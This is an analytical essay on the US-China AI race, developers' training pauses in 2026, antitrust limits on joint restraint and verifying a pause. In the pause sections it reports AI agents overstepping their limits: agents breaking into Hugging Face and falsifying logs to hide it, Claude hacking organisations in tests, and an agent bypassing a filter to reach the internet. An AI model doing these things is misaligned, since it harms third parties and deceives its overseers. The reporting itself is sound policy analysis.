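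The figures may even be too high. Specialists who want American protection have a motive to say that their country would go nuclear without it, though Blankenship found no sign that current or former officials exaggerated more than others. He also ran the survey about two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when respondents probably saw Russia as a greater threat, so the prospect of losing American protection may have affected them more than it would have in 2021. But a small, unrepresentative sample may miss the few countries where a bomb is a serious possibility. In a 2024 survey of South Korean specialists by Victor Cha, which Blankenship cites, 53% opposed acquiring nuclear weapons, but a majority would have supported it if an American government turned away from its allies.

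A conditional threat of abandonment raised support less than outright abandonment did, which fits Gerzhoy's argument that an ally will comply if doing so keeps its protection. But the survey made protection conditional on higher defence spending, so it did not test the threat that mattered in Seoul and Bonn, which was to abandon an ally for building a bomb.

### Protected allies and equal rivals

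Security guarantees probably restrain some allies, especially when the promises are specific and backed by conventional forces. Lasting cooperation is a promising inducement, but the evidence for it is mainly observational data of the kind that Bell found fragile. The evidence on threats is the weakest, because governments choose whom to threaten and the most vulnerable states may give in before anyone threatens them.

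Even a precise estimate of these effects would be of little use for understanding a race between the United States and China. Researchers have studied protection by a stronger ally more than any other variable, and neither country has such an ally. The Cold War offers only one pair of comparable superpowers, and forty yearly rows about the same rivalry are much closer to one observation than to forty. Neither superpower gave up the bomb, so there is no reversal to explain. The datasets also mostly record whether a country has a programme or a weapon, not how fast it builds or what limits it accepts, so they would show no change in 1972 or 1987, when the superpowers agreed to their most important limits.

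Monteiro and Debs argue that a state has both the motive and the opportunity to finish a weapon if it faces a serious threat, has no protector and is strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. This is discouraging for AI, because both leading AI powers fit that description if each regards the other's progress as a serious threat.

The research applies better to countries further behind, such as Britain or South Korea, if they have to choose between training their own frontier models and relying on an American promise of access or protection. A reliable promise might keep some of them out of the race, and having fewer competitors would make an agreement easier to reach, but the promise would not reassure the two leading countries.

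## What governments' conduct shows about their motives in the AI race

Reassurance could slow the competition between the United States and China only if mutual fear drives much of it. American officials often say it does, and some of their policies support this claim, but they have also made decisions that fear does not explain well. Chinese officials talk more about growth and control than about beating a rival, and outsiders disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence.

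Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. An official who talks about winning the SI race may therefore mean AI in general, so the phrase is not evidence that the government plans to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

### American fear and American money

The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and lead American negotiator with China on AI, has put more weight on fear. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative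 For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Jervis thought restraint was hardest for a state that believes this.

This fear has led the United States to accept economic losses that a government concerned only with growth would have avoided. In October 2022 it stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and American firms lost sales in one of their largest markets.

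But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was still powerful, and a government that cared only about security would probably not let a rival it feared buy it. Supporters also make a security argument for the sales, which they say keep China dependent on American technology and slow the growth of its own chip industry, but those aims don't explain why the government would take a share of the proceeds.

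Trump has given different reasons for resisting limits on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The November reason is clearly financial, but the wish to preserve American leadership could come from fear or from pride in being first.

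Fear of falling behind is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a joint freeze. If the United States and China both kept to a freeze on large training runs, it would preserve the American lead. Officials who want to stay ahead should find that attractive unless they expect China to cheat or to catch up through better algorithms during the freeze. Neither government appears to have proposed such a freeze to the other, so nobody knows whether Washington would refuse it out of distrust or because it wants the economic gains.

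The argument about China is also useful in domestic politics. ChinaTechNews.com noted that Trump has aimed his warnings largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development, at a time when state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. This is the pattern Sagan warned about, in which people who want a programme for other reasons find a foreign threat convenient, though the fear may still be sincere.

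Domestic politics could also change the policy without any change in China. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and one Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. The cabinet is divided too. Bessent complained that month that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of some Nvidia chips. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, said that Beijing did not really know whom it could talk to in Washington.

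### Export controls as a source of Chinese insecurity

The chip controls are an example of the security dilemma. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". American officials see the controls as defensive, because advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the controls "economic coercion" in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

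China also can't end the controls by behaving differently. When Ford threatened South Korea, Park could keep American help by giving up his plutonium plant. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead offers China no such exchange, so it gives Chinese leaders a reason to make their own chips without encouraging them to hold back in AI.

Each side has answered the other's moves. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. Both governments shelved these measures under a trade truce. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia,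 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, CNA reported, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said China needed to stop the spiral of controls.

China's response to the H200 is harder to interpret. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving in September. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected superintelligence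 within two or three years, and believed the first to build it would win everything, should have wanted every chip it could get. Beijing's apparent preference for independence suggests that it expects a longer contest. It may also fear that the United States would cut off the supply at a critical moment, and the controls have given it reason to.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is partly a fiction. China competes in AI, but he finds little evidence that its government is making a determined attempt to reach superintelligence first. The story could still come true. If American leaders act as though a decisive race is under way, by cutting off China's access to chips and calling for a new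 Manhattan Project, Chinese leaders may conclude that winning really would be decisive and start racing too. Americans would then see the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even before one began, because it discourages caution and cooperation.

Chinese official texts give his view some support. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it measures success largely by the size of the industry, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for core AI businesses. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI by people and firms, and aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets reflect a concern with growth, and the 2017 ambition to lead the world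 is also about prestige. China also insists that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). This position would increase China's standing among countries that have little say over the technology.

Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build general AI. In April 2023 its Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, a word that can mean either "general-purpose" or "general" in the sense of matching people at most tasks. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, and his company had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.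 Government documents about household devices don't rule out a secret race, because a government that wanted to hide one would have reason to publish them.

Spending on AI does not establish what motivates the governments of the United States and China, because most of the money comes from companies. Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but private investors were to provide the $500 billion it planned to put into American data centres. Alibaba's plan was also large, though less than a ninth of that amount. Companies may spend such sums to win customers, regardless of what their governments fear.

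Most likely, several Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and their government helps them without having made it a national goal. If so, China's position looks something like nuclear hedging. A country that stays close behind the leader, trains many engineers and builds its own chips can decide later whether to race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters most in this situation, because American conduct could still affect China's decision.

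His argument explains past events less well. China published its plan to lead the world in AI five years before the American chip controls, and it had been subsidising its own chip industry since 2014. American policy therefore strengthened ambitions that already existed. American officials also cannot simply wait for proof of a Chinese programme, because it might come too late for them to respond. In the 1950s, the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles was a costly mistake, but nobody in Washington could be sure of that until satellites had photographed the Soviet bases. Satellite photographs cannot show the purpose of a training run.

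### From the September summit to Shenzhen

In 2026 the two governments took four steps to reduce the dangers of their competition.

| Step | Fear it addresses |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Misunderstanding of the other side's intentions |
| A channel for reporting serious AI incidents | Mistaking an accident for an attack |
| A planned exchange of methods for testing models before release | Careless development by the other side |
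| An understanding that people stay involved in military decisions | A war that machines start or escalate |

None of them limits training, and none addresses the fear that the other side will gain a decisive lead.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May without signing anything. Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be such talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of official talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House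 did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such a channel would already have been useful. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

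People draw a comparison with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but both countries kept building missiles and did not agree on any limits for nine years. Chris McGuire, a former American official also quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

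In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, but added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing these methods could make both sides' models safer without revealing much about how capable the models are, so neither would have to expose a weakness. But the sharing is voluntary, and a developer can test a model thoroughly and still train a more dangerous one next.

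Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should be involved in any military decisions made by AI. He then described a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump said that he and Xi thought some minimal safeguards would be good but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

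The Shenzhen understanding is a weaker commitment than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the Lima agreement in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover more kinds of decisions, but neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping it. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved, but may not be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on it. The American military has similar plans. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

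Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two leaders could reach it. Neither gains much from a war that a machine starts by mistake, so each can accept such a rule without trusting the other about anything else.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. There is no clear public evidence that it took place. Guo Shan also told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

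### Whether restraint would hand China the lead

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese AI developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The analysis casts doubt on the claim, often made by American opponents of limits on AI, that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down.

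The first figure comes mainly from Epoch, a research organisation that finds Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The second relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute Chinese firms rent abroad. Past progress suggests that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover an estimated 6.5 months of that through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag Epoch observes.

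ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Besides distillation, Chinese developers can copy techniques that American companies have paid to discover, buy training data months later at a much lower price, or steal secrets. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. By the same logic, American racing speeds China up, so the United States gains less of a lead by going faster than it would if nobody could copy it.

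If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then American developers might lose roughly 3.25 months for each halving of their compute.

| American compute | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times China's | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
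| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

American developers would lose only part of their lead if they gave up half their compute. They could lose all of it if they gave up three quarters and followers gained a fixed 6.5 months by copying the leader. That gain probably shrinks as the gap closes, because a follower has less to copy from a leader that is barely ahead.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing new models. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries may not shrink. But American companies would keep training more capable models in private, so the rule would do little to reduce the danger that people lose control of one during development.

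The American lead may be longer or shorter than the headline figures. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so one ChinaTalk writer would add about two months to the lead. But in April, Bessent put it at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Evidence on how much distillation helps is also scarce, and other estimates of its effect vary a good deal.

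Some people object that Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many efficient methods, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. A stronger objection is that the average lag hides a smaller one in programming. Chinese developers seem to have copied American models most in that area, because a model's code and actions are visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in one campaign, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. AI research is largely software work, so a short lag in programming could matter more than a long one elsewhere.

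American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown would then slow China less.

So the United States could probably exercise some restraint without losing its lead to China. A complete and indefinite stop would be more likely to give China the lead, since China would eventually catch up if it alone kept advancing. How soon depends on how fast it could advance without new American models to copy. The estimates also assume that China stays short of chips. Chip controls therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but China regards them as an attack on its development. Lifting them to reassure Beijing would shrink the American lead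 and make slowing down riskier.

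## What developers' pauses and statements show about their motives

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI developers, held back part of their work five times. Neither company gave a competitor's restraint as its reason. Four times a company's own models had misbehaved, and the fifth time Anthropic said it wanted a higher standard of safety. If the companies were driven only by fear of competitors, they would have waited for a sign that competitors would hold back too. Yet both complained that competition made it hard to slow down alone, and Anthropic had already changed its policy because of competition.

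### Anthropic's February policy

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

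This is the most direct evidence that a developer has a security motive. Companies often mention rivals when arguing against regulation, which requires no sacrifice, but this company gave up a promise that had helped its reputation. The change also fits a commercial motive, since a company that cared only about revenue would want to be free to keep up with rivals. If every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only while nobody was close behind.

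By June, Anthropic was arguing that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to Quartz (2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

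The former Treasury official Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if an assurance would be enough, they are describing a trust game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say that an assurance would be enough, since it gains whenever the others stop, so the companies' actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements.

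### Five pauses in four months

OpenAI paused first, after agents built on its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses scored tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a fairly narrow pause that covered outside cybersecurity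 tests and the riskier simulated tasks its models practise on.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet, then queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

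News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Company researchers had raised concerns about the model, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The decision kept a finished product off the market but did not by itself limit training.

Anthropic's last delay was the only one not prompted by a particular failure. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that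 dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

These episodes show that a developer will sometimes stop while its competitors carry on, which the simplest account of a race driven by fear doesn't predict. But a company whose models hack strangers risks lawsuits, new regulation and losing customers, so self-interest explains the pauses of August and September about as well as conscience does. Some of the safety work also helps a company against its rivals. During the latest delay, for instance, Anthropic has moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

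There is little sign that competitors followed OpenAI's September pause. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading developers, including OpenAI, had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down. Anthropic's own delay came about two months later, and Amodei did not give OpenAI's pause as the reason. The episode is weak evidence of how competitors respond when one company stops, because OpenAI had not promised to stay stopped and competitors could not check how much it had stopped.

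Anthropic's six-week delay is also small compared with its recent acceleration. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year but lost six full weeks of progress to the delay, it would still advance about 77% further than in a year at the old speed.

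### Asking everyone to slow down

Developers were discussing joint restraint long before the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. Under the procedure set out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause related work and notify the others, who would pause too until safety precautions were in place.

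In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) lists one criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. But the signatories' complaint was that a company can stop only its own work, not its competitors'.

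Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the request into a plan on 12 September. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he wrote, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

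- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so he was trying to address both a commercial fear and a national one.

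The heads of the main American competitors replied within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also called xAI) makes Grok. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If so, companies would keep training more dangerous models in private.

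Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call for a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive applies to dangers that customers face, but the organisations that the models hacked were harmed whether or not they were customers. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

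Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company can do all of this and still train models as fast as before, which may be why some companies that did not back a slowdown signed the accord.

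### The November proposals

By November, Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for legislation on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the use of AI to build its successors, and the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, a developer could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. A regulator could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. For now, Anthropic voluntarily keeps each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training.

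OpenAI answered a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and for the first threshold it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

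This is a nearly pure case of the security dilemma for developers. OpenAI took a small step to ease it by publishing its perplexity scores over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI considers it the nearest thing to an IQ for models and regards its own scores as commercially sensitive. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. UA.News points out that OpenAI also did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the shared standards. Without a penalty, a cautious company would still have to trust its competitors to follow them.

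Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing evidence, and Anthropic has begun working with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the same access as an employee, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. It also supports the prediction in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that rivals will resist any institution that requires them to share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage.

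Openness may not reassure anyone either. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff, which METR used to estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed. A competitor reading that estimate would have had more reason to hurry.

### Investors and the advantage of being ahead

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record. Eleven days later it announced the six-week training delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. They may have thought it too short to matter or welcomed rules that would favour the leading company, or the price may have risen for some other reason. In September, by contrast, AI shares fell after the industry's leaders called for a general slowdown, and Martin expects the markets to push companies away from restraint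 even if their leaders sincerely want it. Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, which is some evidence that developers do not always put money first.

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules because the rules would keep them ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before its listing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this argument is taking place in front of a public that distrusts the industry.

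A rule can help or hurt the leading developer. An equal delay for everyone helps the leader by preserving the existing order. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But a capability threshold stops the most advanced developer first and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei prefers thresholds to limits on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. His proposals would therefore hurt Anthropic in some ways and help it in others, and they are not conclusive evidence of whether profit or safety matters more to him.

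### Antitrust law and joint restraint

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to slow AI development could count as such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, building their case on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

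Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had hurt their position by talking about a slowdown, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output. He thought they should have talked about joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful. Shared standards can also carry antitrust risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

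The companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and regulators had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that an American law on joint research gives only partial protection. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration, ProMarket notes. But when AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

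Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for companies to commit jointly to a pace of development, the promise that would reassure competitors most. A company can still pause alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic made matching promises about evaluators without waiting for an exemption. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other.

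### What an assurance from competitors would change

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would earn a company $1 billion a month, and that releasing it two months after competitors release theirs would also lose the company $3 billion in business to them. A two-month delay would cost the company $5 billion if it waited alone, but only $2 billion if its competitors waited too, because it would keep its customers. An assurance that competitors would wait would therefore remove most of the commercial cost in this example, but the company would still lose two months of income, and its investors might still object.

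Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first is a security motive, so even a perfect assurance from China would leave him with two reasons to continue. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would show how much of his case depends on rivals. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, but that condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the danger, not on what others do.

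Assurances among American companies would not cover China, and opponents of regulation rely on this. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks argues that an American regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same constraints. This objection is weaker against a short delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month one. But he wants an extra year or two for safety research, which would use up even a twelve-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too, either by agreement or because they had less American work to copy.

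## Checking a pause in training, and how long it can last

If the United States and China both paused for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, each would need proof that the other had stopped. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things a party might have to prove, including how much compute it has, how it trained a model and how people use the model. To trust a pause, a rival mainly needs to know where the chips are, what they are running and whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, but it is harder to tell what the chips are running. Even a perfect check would protect a rival only if it detected a violation early enough for the rival to respond.

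### Chips compared with missiles and uranium

A satellite photograph of a missile silo stays useful for years because nobody can quickly convert a silo to another use. Uranium has peaceful uses as well as military ones, but inspectors can measure how much enters and leaves a plant. The IAEA made a similar check in South Africa, comparing the uranium produced with the uranium accounted for.

AI chips, like uranium, can be produced in only a few places. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the market for the fast memory stacked beside AI chips. But a chip can switch from serving customers to training a model in minutes, and the trained model is a file, which inspectors cannot weigh as they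 would uranium. Inspectors therefore need a record of how the owner uses the chips, as well as the number of chips.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Five months on 100,000 chips is about 360 million chip-hours. In a country with 1 million such chips, which supply 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, a run of that size would use about 4% of the year's chip time, so inspectors could rule it out only by accounting for about 96% of that time. In a country with 200,000 chips, the run would use about 21%, so they would need to account for about 79%.

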